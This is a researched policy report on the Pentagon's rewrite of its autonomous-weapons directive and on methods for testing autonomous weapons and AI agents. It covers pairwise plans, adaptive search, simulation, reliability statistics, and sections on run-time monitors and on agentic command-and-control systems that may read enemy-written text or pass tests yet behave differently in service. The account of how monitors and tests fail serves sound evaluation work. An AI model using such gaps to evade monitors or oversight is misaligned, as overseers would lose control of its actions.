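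Kane and Chaudhry, who think many of the old barriers should have been removed, criticize the memorandum for providing no money to ensure that AI systems are reliable and naming no office to do the work. The criticism is not entirely fair, because the memorandum orders the Secretary of Defense, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days. It also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range. But the range depends on future appropriations, and standard methods are of little use without enough people to apply them.

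The 90 days ended on 3 September. As of early December 2026, it was unconfirmed whether the Pentagon had issued the rewritten directive or what it contained. Congress must be notified, but the notice to its committees may never become public. Until a new text appears, outsiders can examine only the 2023 procedure.

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth with six questions about the rewrite. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including when software recommends the target. He also asked what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, whether the Pentagon had briefed those countries about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon unit, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

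Gallego's most original argument is that an enemy has a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into attacking the wrong people, because a country whose civilians or soldiers die in an accident may stop American forces from using its bases or airspace. If he is right, the error rate in ordinary trials is a poor guide to the error rate in war, when an enemy will be trying to raise it. The 2023 directive partly addresses this by requiring tests against adversaries who adapt, so shortening those tests would be a particularly bad way to save time. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. When he spoke to NOTUS about a week after sending the letter, he had not heard back.

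Some senators want to put parts of the directive into law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, July 2026). According to NOTUS, the Senate's version of the fiscal year 2027 defence bill would write some of the directive's testing protocols for fully autonomous weapons into statute. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. Testing criteria in statute would survive a rewrite of the directive, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them. A repository of incident reports would help investigators see whether a mistake in one unit had already happened in another.

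The same bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would turn this vague phrase from a directive into law without explaining what such judgment would look like. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The bill had yet to reach the Senate floor in June, and the contents of the final act for 2027 were still unconfirmed in early December, so these provisions are best read as proposals.

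### Speed against caution

The argument for faster approval is that the enemy will not wait. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology may be out of date in six months, and that the United States has to respond to what its adversaries bring to battle. A weapon that needs no radio link is most valuable where the enemy jams radios, because troops there may have nothing else that works. Delay can also lead to more civilian deaths if the new weapon would be more accurate than the one it replaces. The US government made that claim in a 2018 white paper, but it is true only of weapons that perform as hoped, and the tests are meant to check whether they do.

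Some of the loudest complaints about slow approval concern counter-drone weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force as saying it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported in November that Hegseth had followed with guidance to reform the long approval process for buying and fielding such weapons. But a supervised weapon that shoots down drones to protect a base is a standard case for the local-defence exemption, so the senior review in Directive 3000.09 is probably not what has been slowing those weapons down.

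The review may be a bigger obstacle to the cheap attack drones that the Pentagon wants in large numbers. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed their adoption. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial operating capability. The memo also has officials conferring with Congress about giving the command purchasing authority and other powers like those of a military service. The 2023 directive makes the military departments, the defence agencies and one existing command, Special Operations Command, responsible for testing weapons and submitting them for review. If the new command buys its own weapons, someone will have to assign it the same duties.

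Those who urge caution can point to a recent accident. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) recounts how an experimental Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station and had no link to it during the flight. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The directive does not bind Russia, but a similar review could have missed the problem if it concentrated on target recognition, because the drone seems to have failed at flying instead. An American equivalent might not need senior approval, because it would count as semi-autonomous if an operator had selected those particular tanks.

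*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October review by Congress's auditors, in which officials acknowledged that AI weapons and other projects do not always adhere closely to the Pentagon's own AI guidelines. The projects surveyed included weapons for target recognition. The finding is relevant to reviews under Directive 3000.09 because senior officials must verify consistency with the department's AI principles at both stages. However, it does not show that anyone skipped a review, and departing from a guideline does not in itself make a weapon dangerous.

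The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about reliability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that frontier AI models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the company wanted to keep Claude out of them. The government would not accept the restriction, and Hegseth directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a step covered in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The government's stated worry was that a supplier could interfere with a system. NSPM-11, which came later, requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. A certifying official would have to consider both the risk that a model makes bad decisions and the risk that its supplier switches it off.

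Kane and Chaudhry doubt that skipping evaluation gets AI into use faster, because operators learn to distrust a system when nobody knows how it fails, and they work around it. In May 2026 the Pentagon went from one authorised supplier of frontier AI on its most secret networks to eight, without a matching increase in the staff and facilities to evaluate their systems. If that is typical, testing capacity is the main constraint, and removing the senior approvals would save less time than their critics hope.

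Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official assigned to update the directive in 2022, is fairly relaxed about the rewrite. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys, though he would like Congress to protect the human role in decisions to use force. Commanders have good reason to want weapons that work, but the Army had the same reason in 2003 and still went to war with a fault in its Patriot missile system that its testers had already found.

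## The Pentagon's test guidebook and the problem of covering an envelope

Directive 3000.09 requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" in an autonomous weapon, but it leaves testers to work out how. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook, about 200 pages long, sets out 15 challenges and 29 methods. It is not binding and does not claim that the methods guarantee success. Most of the methods address the problem of judging a weapon's behaviour in situations that nobody has tested.

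### Writing down the envelope

Testers start by breaking the mission into tasks, and the tasks into behaviours they can observe and measure. For the launcher-hunting loitering munition, the tasks include staying inside its approved square, telling launchers from other trucks, deciding whether to attack, and ending the mission safely when time runs out.

Writing requirements for an autonomous system often goes wrong. They have to cover everything because there is no crew to fill the gaps. The Department of Defense gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without hitting anything else. Engineers who don't know autonomy well might write that the arm shall not touch objects and also that it shall grasp the tool, which is impossible. They might list the objects to avoid, but the list will omit anything someone later leaves on the bench. Or they might drop the requirement as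 untestable, and then the designer has to guess.

Testers then choose *factors*, the conditions they vary because each might change the result. The guidebook names ten for weather alone, including humidity and the angle of the sun. Terrain, bystanders, enemy actions and friendly units add many more, as do the distances and timing between them. The department estimates that a system could easily encounter billions or trillions of combinations of factors.

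Testers also choose what to measure. The obvious measure is whether the munition destroyed the launcher, but it can do so even when the software made a bad decision. The guidebook describes a self-driving car whose vision software might stop for a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. The car would pass every test that used a real stop sign. To catch this kind of error, the department recommends building in tools that record how the software classified each object and reached its decision. It admits that these records can overwhelm the people analysing them and may still not explain what a learned model did.

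### Physical envelopes and decision envelopes

Aircraft testers are used to a *physical envelope*, the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. They start in the middle and work outwards, relying on aerodynamic theory to predict how the aircraft will behave between the points they have flown.

An autonomous system also has a *decision envelope*, which can be pictured as a map of situations, each marked with what the system chooses to do in it. The borders, where a small change in the situation changes the choice, matter most to a tester. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) argues that simulation tools will have to explore this envelope instead of the familiar physical one. The paper comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research body that works for the US government.

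Suppose the munition passes over a crane truck twice, at the same height and speed. On the first pass the crane lies flat, and the munition flies on. On the second the crane is slightly raised, the software misclassifies it as a launch rail, and the munition attacks. Both passes are at the same point in the physical envelope, so a tester who varied only height and speed would never find the boundary between flying on and attacking.

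Some decision envelopes are easy to map. A car's anti-lock brakes compare one well-understood sensor reading with a threshold, so testers can drive the car in conditions on both sides of it. Each extra sensor adds a dimension to the map, and with enough sensors, testers can't explore all of it. Memory makes mapping even harder, because if the munition's choice depends on what it detected ten minutes ago, it can choose differently in two identical scenes.

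Engineers who find a bad decision do not yet know what to repair. Sparrow and colleagues divide a decision into perceiving, reasoning and selecting an action. The munition that attacked the crane truck may have misread the picture. It may have read the picture correctly but wrongly inferred that the enemy was disguising launchers as cranes. Or it may have recognised a probable crane truck and attacked anyway, because its battery was low and its rules favoured using the warhead. All three look the same from outside, so Sparrow and colleagues consider instruments inside the software essential.

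Engineers can't fix some errors without causing others. A radar that detects movement by the Doppler effect should find fast vehicles easily, so if it misses them, engineers can find and fix the fault. When the radar is looking for slow vehicles, wind can cause false alarms. Raising the detection threshold prevents some of these but also makes the radar miss some real targets. A stationary vehicle may be indistinguishable from its background, whatever the engineers do. Sparrow and colleagues apply this to two Tesla cars that ran into stationary fire engines while on autopilot. The cars' software ignored stationary objects because the radar gave too many false alarms, and it relied on the driver to avoid those objects. The software had therefore probably worked as its designers intended. When testers find an error that results from a trade-off like this, someone with authority has to decide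 which mistakes are more tolerable.

### Fifteen tests for 59,049 combinations

Even if testers cut the munition's envelope down to ten conditions with three values each, they would have 3^10, or 59,049, combinations to test. If each live trial took an hour, flying every combination around the clock would take more than six years.

A common shortcut is *pairwise testing*, which assumes that most faults appear when two particular conditions coincide, such as night and snow, regardless of the other eight. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, which makes 405 combinations to cover. Each trial sets all ten conditions, so it covers 45 combinations. Nine trials would be enough if none repeated a combination. With ten conditions some repetition is unavoidable, but about fifteen well-chosen trials cover all 405.

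A smaller version fits on the page. Four conditions with three values make 81 combinations, and these nine trials include every pair of values.

| Trial | Light | Ground | Vehicle | Satellite navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Sand | Launcher in the open | Normal |
| 2 | Day | Grass | Launcher under netting | Jammed |
| 3 | Day | Snow | Crane truck | False signal |
| 4 | Dusk | Sand | Launcher under netting | False signal |
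| 5 | Dusk | Grass | Crane truck | Normal |
| 6 | Dusk | Snow | Launcher in the open | Jammed |
| 7 | Night | Sand | Crane truck | Jammed |
| 8 | Night | Grass | Launcher in the open | False signal |
| 9 | Night | Snow | Launcher under netting | Normal |

Suppose the munition mistakes a crane truck for a launcher only on snowy nights, when the truck's outline is blurred and its engine stands out against the cold ground. Trial 3 has the truck in snow, trial 7 has it at night, and trial 9 has a snowy night without it. No trial has the truck on a snowy night, so the munition passes all nine despite the fault.

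The ten conditions in the full example produce 3,240 combinations of three values, and fifteen trials can include at most 1,800 of them. Testers can cover every triple by running more trials (at least 27, and in practice more), which is still far fewer than the 59,049 needed to test every combination of all ten conditions. But a learned model's behavior may depend on five or six conditions together, and the number of trials needed rises quickly with each condition added to the combinations being covered.

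Pairwise plans have other gaps. The table lists "dusk" as one value, although the light changes continuously and the munition's choice may change halfway through dusk. The plan ignores the order of events, so it treats jamming that begins during the final dive like jamming that began before launch. It may also test each pair only once, and a single test will usually miss a fault that appears one time in fifty.

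The plan also covers only the conditions that someone thought to list. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, describes six F-22 fighters whose computers crashed over the Pacific in February 2007, disabling their navigation, fuel systems and part of their communications. The software apparently could not handle the change of date at the international date line. The aircraft made it home with difficulty, and engineers soon fixed the fault. Trials that all took place on one side of the line would not have revealed it, however much they varied the weather and enemy radars.

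Specialists disagree about how much statistical test planning can achieve. The Department of Defense requires it for its systems and regards coverage as the most important problem such planning can address for autonomy. Sparrow and colleagues doubted that traditional designed experiments could guarantee adequate coverage, because there are too many combinations and the systems respond too abruptly. They also rejected random sampling, because a tester can't draw a representative sample without knowing how often each situation will occur. Nobody knows that about a future war, and an enemy who chooses situations on purpose makes it even harder to predict. Their objection is to the claim that planning can guarantee coverage. Fifteen planned trials are still much better than fifteen convenient ones, but passing them mostly shows that some simple faults are absent.

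### Searching for the border

An adaptive search uses each result to choose the next trial, so it concentrates trials where the system's behaviour changes, whereas a fixed plan spreads them evenly.

When only one condition varies, the method is simple. Suppose that in simulation the munition recognises a launcher when visibility is 1,000 metres and fails at 200. Testers try 600. If it succeeds, the point where it starts to fail lies between 200 and 600, so they try 400, and so on. Each run halves the gap, and after seven runs they have located that point to within about six metres. Testing at evenly spaced intervals would have taken about 130 runs to do the same.

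When there are many possible test conditions, testers need software to choose which ones to run. They run an initial batch of simulations, fit a rough statistical model to the results, and use it to predict where the outcome changes fastest or varies most. They then simulate those conditions, update the model and repeat. The Department of Defense recommends such tools for finding isolated odd results and tracing the borders where outcomes change. The search uses only the system's inputs and outputs, so it works even on a learned model that nobody can interpret. It also gives testers a shortlist of conditions where a live trial would be worth the money.

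A border may reflect correct behaviour. The munition should stop recognising launchers at some density of fog, as long as it then declines to attack. Someone has to judge whether the system's choice on each side of the border is right, but the guidebook says that complex combat scenarios may have no established correct answer.

The search can also miss a small patch of bad decisions surrounded by good ones, because the nearby results give no sign of it. In the crane-truck example, results would look fine at night or in snow until a run happened to combine both with the truck. Sparrow and colleagues considered efficient searching a key part of the answer but warned that it might not be enough. Testers also can't estimate the failure rate from the results, because the search is designed to find failures.

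### How a simulation earns trust

All this searching relies on simulation. The Department of Defense distinguishes three kinds of test by how much of each is real. In a *constructive* simulation, simulated people operate simulated equipment, often much faster than real time. In a *virtual* simulation, real people use simulated controls. A *live* test uses real equipment in a real place. Testers can also mix them: a real munition might fly over an empty desert while its software receives computer-generated pictures of launchers, so that it can "attack" one beside a simulated clinic without endangering anyone.

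Methods that cover many situations do so by simplifying them, while the most realistic trials are slow and expensive. The guidebook therefore has testers alternate between the two in a cycle:

1. They take one component, such as the camera and its recognition software, and run it through a very large batch of simulated situations.
2. They set aside the situations in which it clearly succeeds or clearly fails, because more runs there would teach them little.
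3. They take the remaining situations to more realistic tests. They might run the software on the munition's own processor, to check that it decides in time, and then fly it on a cheap stand-in aircraft.
4. If the realistic results match the simulated ones, they add another component or a wider range of conditions and begin again. If the results differ, the simulation probably contains a mistake, so they correct it and rerun the earlier batch.

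The stand-ins can range from a foam hobby aircraft to the X-62A, a modified fighter jet. By the end of the cycle, testers fly the complete munition in realistic exercises.

The second step carries a risk because the testers use the simulation to choose where to run live trials. If it wrongly shows snow to be an easy case for the munition, they will run few live trials on snow and may never discover the error. They can guard against this by running some live trials on cases that look easy in the simulation.

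Pentagon rules require officials to accredit each simulation for a specific use. A model that predicts how the munition flies in wind may be useless for predicting which trucks it will attack. To get a simulation accredited, testers run the same scenarios in the simulation and on the range, and compare the results. The guidebook asks them to compare the spread of results as well as the average. Suppose the simulated munition recognises launchers at 2,000 metres, give or take 100, while the real one also averages 2,000 but ranges from 1,200 to 2,800. A commander who relied on the simulation would expect the real munition to be much more consistent than it is.

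It also recommends that the government own the simulation, to keep it independent of the developer, and that testers run the weapon's actual software inside it. Vendors may refuse access to that software on the grounds that it is proprietary, so the department advises negotiating for access in the contract.

Engineers call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the *reality gap*. Some causes are mundane. Decision software that works only at normal speed may behave unrealistically when a simulation runs fast, which defeats much of the purpose of simulating. Two widely used simulation engines, Unity and Unreal, handle rotation differently, which complicates connecting them to live equipment. Other causes, such as the effects of dust, glare and worn lenses on a camera, are harder to remove.

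The enemy is the least realistic part of any simulation. The Department of Defense acknowledges that nobody has data on how adversaries will behave in a future war, and that adversaries conceal their plans and deliberately mislead observers. Testers can check simulated fog against real fog, but they have no real enemy to check the simulated one against, so they have to guess at its decoys and tactics. Simulation is therefore least trustworthy for encounters with an enemy, which are also the hardest situations to arrange in live trials.

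The department acknowledges in the guidebook that realistic simulation tools for autonomous systems were either undeveloped or in their infancy in 2025, and that test ranges lacked the software to evaluate such systems. The few existing facilities had mostly been developed for single projects. Experienced military testers and autonomy experts often did not know each other's fields. Several of the guidebook's sections on tools contain only a promise to add them later.

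### Monitors that take over

If engineers cannot test every decision, they can try to limit the harm a bad one does. A *run-time monitor* is a simpler, separately checked program that tracks an autonomous system and takes over when the system is about to break a safety limit. The munition's monitor might project the munition's path from its position, heading and speed several times a second. If that path crossed the edge of the approved square, the monitor would override the steering and turn the munition back or send it to a safe crash site.

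The monitor does not depend on how the learned software reaches its decisions, so engineers can replace that software and keep the monitor. Testers can also try riskier manoeuvres when a reliable monitor will catch mistakes. The Department of Defense also accepts weaker evidence about the autonomous software when a validated monitor guards it, because the certifying official then mainly needs to know that the system stays within agreed risks.

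This trade-off is worthwhile for limits that a simple program can check, such as position. A rule against attacking crane trucks is much harder to enforce, because the monitor would have to recognise crane trucks, which is the task the learned software failed at. If both programs rely on the same camera, a blurred picture may cause errors in both. Engineers could require confirmation from a second kind of sensor before any attack. That would help, but it would make the monitor more complicated and harder to verify. According to the guidebook, defining a safety boundary in many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. The monitor also takes computing power from the system it guards and needs its own testing.

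Taking over control can itself be dangerous. The guidebook describes a 2023 case in which experts examined plans for flight-testing an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The plans had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. The experts used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for identifying how each command could cause harm if it comes at the wrong time, lasts too long or does not come at all. They found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. The issues included handovers in which it was sometimes unclear whether the human or the software was in control, inadequate protection against exceeding the aircraft's flight limits, and a possibly unsafe manoeuvre that was meant to return control safely to a person.

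### Testing after fielding

Many of the most serious failures are very rare, so the Department of Defense wants testing to continue after systems are fielded. The systems would record their own performance, units would keep running them through realistic exercises, and *red teams*, groups that play the enemy, would keep trying to make them fail. This requires money and staff for as long as the weapon is in use, and the exercises may interrupt normal operations.

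Continued testing also helps when the mission changes. The guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for buildings and other stationary targets. When crews needed to hit moving vehicles, they worked out new techniques for using the same bomb. An autonomous munition has no crew to make that adjustment. If commanders want it to hunt fuel trucks, testers must find out whether the old evidence still applies, and commanders may need the answer within days.

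The drawback of continued testing is that some of the failures it reveals will happen in combat, to real people. In one of the guidebook's ethical problems, commanders badly want an autonomous system for an upcoming operation. It could save lives, but nobody has tested it in some of the expected conditions, and it has already behaved in unintended ways several times. The guidebook offers no answer, but a partial one follows from its advice to certify systems task by task. The commanders could use the system only for tasks and conditions in which it has been dependable. That works only if the testers kept good records of where it failed and the enemy doesn't change the conditions.

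### Agents that take orders in plain language

The guidebook applies to machines that act physically and excludes decision aids that do not, which are a growing group. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. These agents are AI models that use tools and a memory to pursue a goal through many steps without instructions for each one.

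*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, August 2026) examines how much confidence existing test methods can justify in such agents. It reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them. Testers assume, for example, that a system will behave similarly when they repeat a test, that its objectives will stay the same, and that earlier evidence still applies. Agents weaken all eight assumptions. In the paper's terms, a case for fielding a system needs claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. An agent can pass every required test, making the claims and evidence look sound, even though the argument that it will behave the same way in the field has failed.

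Richard and colleagues point out that established methods need some way to divide up or bound the possible behaviours, though not a list of every one, so that a sample can stand for the whole. The table of nine trials worked because light had three values, but an order in ordinary language has no such values. A commander might tell an agent to "slow the armoured column before dawn", which could mean jamming its radios, blocking a road or destroying a bridge that civilians also use. The agent might produce a different plan if the order said "delay" instead of "slow", or because of a remark the commander made an hour earlier.

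There is also no obvious way to search for the border. Testers can try a visibility halfway between 200 and 1,000 metres, but there is no halfway point between two sentences. Orders that differ by one word ("do not cross the river", "do cross the river") can be opposites, and orders with no words in common can mean the same thing. It is worth sorting orders into types and trying many wordings of each, but testers cannot know that they have covered every type.

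The order is also only part of the agent's input. The agent chooses which sources to consult and which tools to use, so some of its inputs do not exist until it is running. An enemy may have written some of the text it finds. Each step's output becomes the next step's input, so a small early variation can grow into a different plan. Because the agent keeps a memory of earlier work, one that passed its tests in April may behave differently in service in May, even if no engineer has changed it.

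Richard and colleagues conclude that the record does not support broad claims about how a whole system will behave, but that narrower claims may be possible as methods mature. Testers could define a narrow mission, such as proposing supply routes in one region from four named databases. They could judge the agent's whole sequence of steps instead of only its final answer, and measure how much its behaviour varies between identical runs. Engineers could add software that enforces limits while the agent works, much like a run-time monitor, such as preventing it from sending an order to a unit without an officer's approval.

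Some evidence can come only from service, so the paper treats fielding as a decision that officials keep remaking. They would set conditions under which test evidence expires, and a named owner would be responsible for any remaining uncertainty. This is more demanding than the Pentagon's directive, under which a weapon goes back to senior officials when it differs "substantially" from the one they approved. An agent's memory can change its behaviour without anyone deciding to change the agent. An expiry condition would catch such a change, which a rule about modifications might miss.

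The paper argues that agents strain the assumption of human supervision because they work quickly and their reasoning is hard to follow. It does not assess how to test that supervision, which would take experiments with people. In command and control, a commander's approval is often the main safeguard, so confidence in the agent is incomplete without evidence about the commander. Richard and colleagues acknowledge this gap and make it a priority for later research.

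Narrow missions also remove part of the reason for using an agent. If commanders could choose only from a menu of fixed orders, testers could count the inputs again and use their existing methods, but ordinary software might then do the job just as well. As a compromise, the agent could translate a spoken order into a fixed form listing the target, area, time limit and forbidden actions, which the commander would confirm before the agent did anything else. Testers could then examine the translation and the execution separately. The translation would still have unlimited inputs, but a commander who read the form could catch mistakes before the agent acted on them.

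## How much confidence testing can give: a worked example

Once testers have chosen good conditions, they still need to know how many trials to run and what they can conclude from a given number of successes. A short example shows the arithmetic.

Suppose an air base installs an interceptor that fires small missiles at incoming drones and rockets without waiting for an operator's permission. Its radar also follows friendly aircraft, airliners and flocks of birds. Each object it follows is called a *track*, and the air force requires that the interceptor fire at fewer than 1 in 1,000 non-hostile tracks. With the missiles disconnected, testers present one non-hostile track per trial and record whether the software would have fired.

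### Counting clean trials

Call the interceptor's true error rate p. Its chance of handling one track correctly is 1 − p, and its chance of handling n tracks in a row correctly is (1 − p)^n. Testers want a run so long that an interceptor with an unacceptable error rate would be unlikely to complete it. By convention they often accept a 5% chance that such an interceptor passes anyway, and call this 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

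n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With p at 0.001, testers need 2,995 trials, all without a wrong engagement. Because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, for small error rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, the required number of trials is about 3/p. After n trials without a wrong engagement, testers can therefore rule out error rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence.

Thirty trials without an error show, at 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 9.5%. An interceptor that fired at one in every eleven friendly aircraft would still have slightly more than a one-in-twenty chance of passing all thirty.

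Any failure lengthens the test. These are the trials needed for 95% confidence:

| Error rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

Before they start, testers have to choose how many trials to run and how many failures to allow. If they plan 2,995 trials with no failures allowed, but respond to a failure by extending the test to 4,740 trials and allowing one, an interceptor that errs on exactly 1 track in 1,000 has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Further extensions raise that chance again.

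The 95% is the chance that an interceptor with exactly the permitted error rate would fail the test, not the chance that the interceptor being tested is safe. Good interceptors can also fail the test. One with half the permitted error rate would complete 2,995 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate would do so about 74% of the time. The longer test that allows two failures raises the chances of passing to about 39% and 97%, so a developer with a decent product might prefer it.

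An interceptor that never fired at anything would pass all of these tests, so the air force also needs a requirement for hostile tracks. Checking that requirement can take far fewer tests. The interceptor needs only 59 successes in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it engages at least 95% of incoming missiles.

### Twenty conditions and ten thousand tracks

A run of 2,995 clean trials supports a claim about the average error rate across the conditions tested. If testers spread the trials evenly over 20 conditions, such as clear nights, dust storms and jammed transponders, each condition gets about 150, and 150 clean trials show only that the error rate in that condition is below about 2%. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 in each condition separately takes 20 times 2,995, or 59,900 trials. Pairwise test plans reduce the number of combinations of conditions that testers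 must cover, but not the number of trials needed for a statistical claim about each combination.

The chance of approval by luck also depends on how officials use the results. If they approve the interceptor only when it passes in all 20 conditions, one that is at the limit in any condition has at most a 5% chance of approval. If they approve it condition by condition, each test is another chance to pass by luck, and an interceptor at the limit in every condition has about a 64% chance of being approved for at least one. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 5,990 clean trials per condition, or nearly 120,000 in all.

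An interceptor that meets the requirement may still engage the wrong targets often. If it follows 10,000 non-hostile tracks a month, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 means ten wrong engagements a month. For a 95% chance of a year without one, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 2.3 million, and demonstrating that takes about seven million trials without an error.

The Patriot systems used in 2003 shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties, so even they would probably have met the requirement. Sorties are only a rough substitute for tracks, but there would have to be 20 times fewer tracks than sorties for the Patriots to reach the limit.

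Engineers in other industries often count failures by the hour. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) lists approximate failure rates for the safety levels in several industries' standards, but warns that the standards do not treat software so simply. For aircraft, the rates run from one failure in 1,000 hours for low-risk functions to one in a billion hours for the most critical. Ten thousand tracks a month is about 14 an hour, so an interceptor that only just met its requirement would make a mistake about every 73 hours. Commanders therefore need an estimate of the number of tracks before a per-track limit is of much use to them.

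### Where the assumptions fail

At a busy base, the air force could collect 2,995 trials in nine days by leaving the interceptor to monitor ordinary traffic with its missiles disconnected. These trials would justify very little confidence, because the formula assumes that the trials are independent, that conditions occur in them as often as they will in use, and that the software stays the same.

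Trials are independent if one trial's result doesn't help predict another's. Nine days of ordinary traffic contain many of the same aircraft on the same routes, so the tracks are not fully independent. If tracks come in groups of ten that the software always treats alike, 2,995 tracks amount to about 300 separate trials and rule out only error rates above 1%. Errors would cluster more in war, because a wrong transponder code, like the one the Black Hawk crews routinely used, can affect every aircraft in a unit.

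The assumption about conditions is harder to satisfy. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no method for converting a result from one environment to another.

Suppose that 99% of the tracks in testing have working transponders, and that the interceptor misjudges 1 in 100,000 of them. The other 1% are silent, and it misjudges 1 in 50 of those. Its overall error rate is about 1 in 4,800, well within the requirement. If jamming and battle damage raise the silent share to 20% in wartime, the error rate rises to about 1 in 250, even though the software is the same.

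Strictly, any change to the software resets the count of clean trials to zero. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it may be than the old one. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair was to run the repaired program for a long time without the repair causing a failure. An air force that reprogrammed the interceptor every month against new decoys would need another 2,995 clean trials each month. Restarting the count seems too strict for a small correction to hand-written code, which leaves most of the code unchanged. It is less clearly too strict for a learned model, because engineers often cannot tell which of its behaviours retraining has left unchanged.

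An enemy who looks for weak points undermines the calculation more than any of this. Suppose the interceptor errs on every aircraft that descends steeply with no transponder signal, and on no others. In peacetime these make up 1 track in 10,000, so its error rate is a tenth of the permitted maximum. An enemy who discovers the flaw can jam transponders whenever friendly aircraft are coming in to land, and the peacetime rate then no longer predicts how often the interceptor will err.

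Lohn observes that attackers, unlike snow, can adapt to interfere with a learned model, and that defences against deliberately altered inputs often fail when they do. Running more trials of the same kind does not solve this problem. If a red team searches hard for altered inputs that defeat the model and finds none, that is good evidence of robustness, but no formula converts that evidence into an error rate.

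### Failure rates too low to test

One in 1,000 is a modest target by the standards of civil engineering. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

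Proving that the cars are safer than human drivers takes even longer. If they were 20% safer, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take roughly 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish that the cars were safe enough to release.

Aviation sets far stricter limits. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, describes a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Observing one failure would take 1.14 million years with a single copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

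Testing would still take too long if engineers repaired the software each time it failed. Butler and Finelli studied a program whose chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. From that trend, they projected that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini found a milder form of this in test data from a command-and-control system. As testers removed bugs, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Testers find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so the bugs that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

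They also showed that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and then sees it run for some period without failing, should expect only even odds that it will run as long again without failing. For the interceptor, 2,995 trials without a failure give about even odds of another 2,995, and the base gets that many tracks in nine days.

Statistical testing can still be useful for software. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that other writers had credited them with fixed numerical limits, such as 1 in 10,000. They had set none, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a safety standard used in many industries, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, while recognising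 how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. An air force could afford 2,995 failure-free live trials of an interceptor, but not seven million.

### Evidence from outside the trials

Assessors can shorten the test by using what engineers already know. In a *Bayesian* analysis, an assessor assigns probabilities to possible error rates before testing and revises them as results come in. Suppose the designers are certain that the interceptor errs on either 1 track in 10,000 or 1 in 100, and consider the two equally likely. After only 300 trials without an error, the probability that the interceptor has the lower error rate is 95%.

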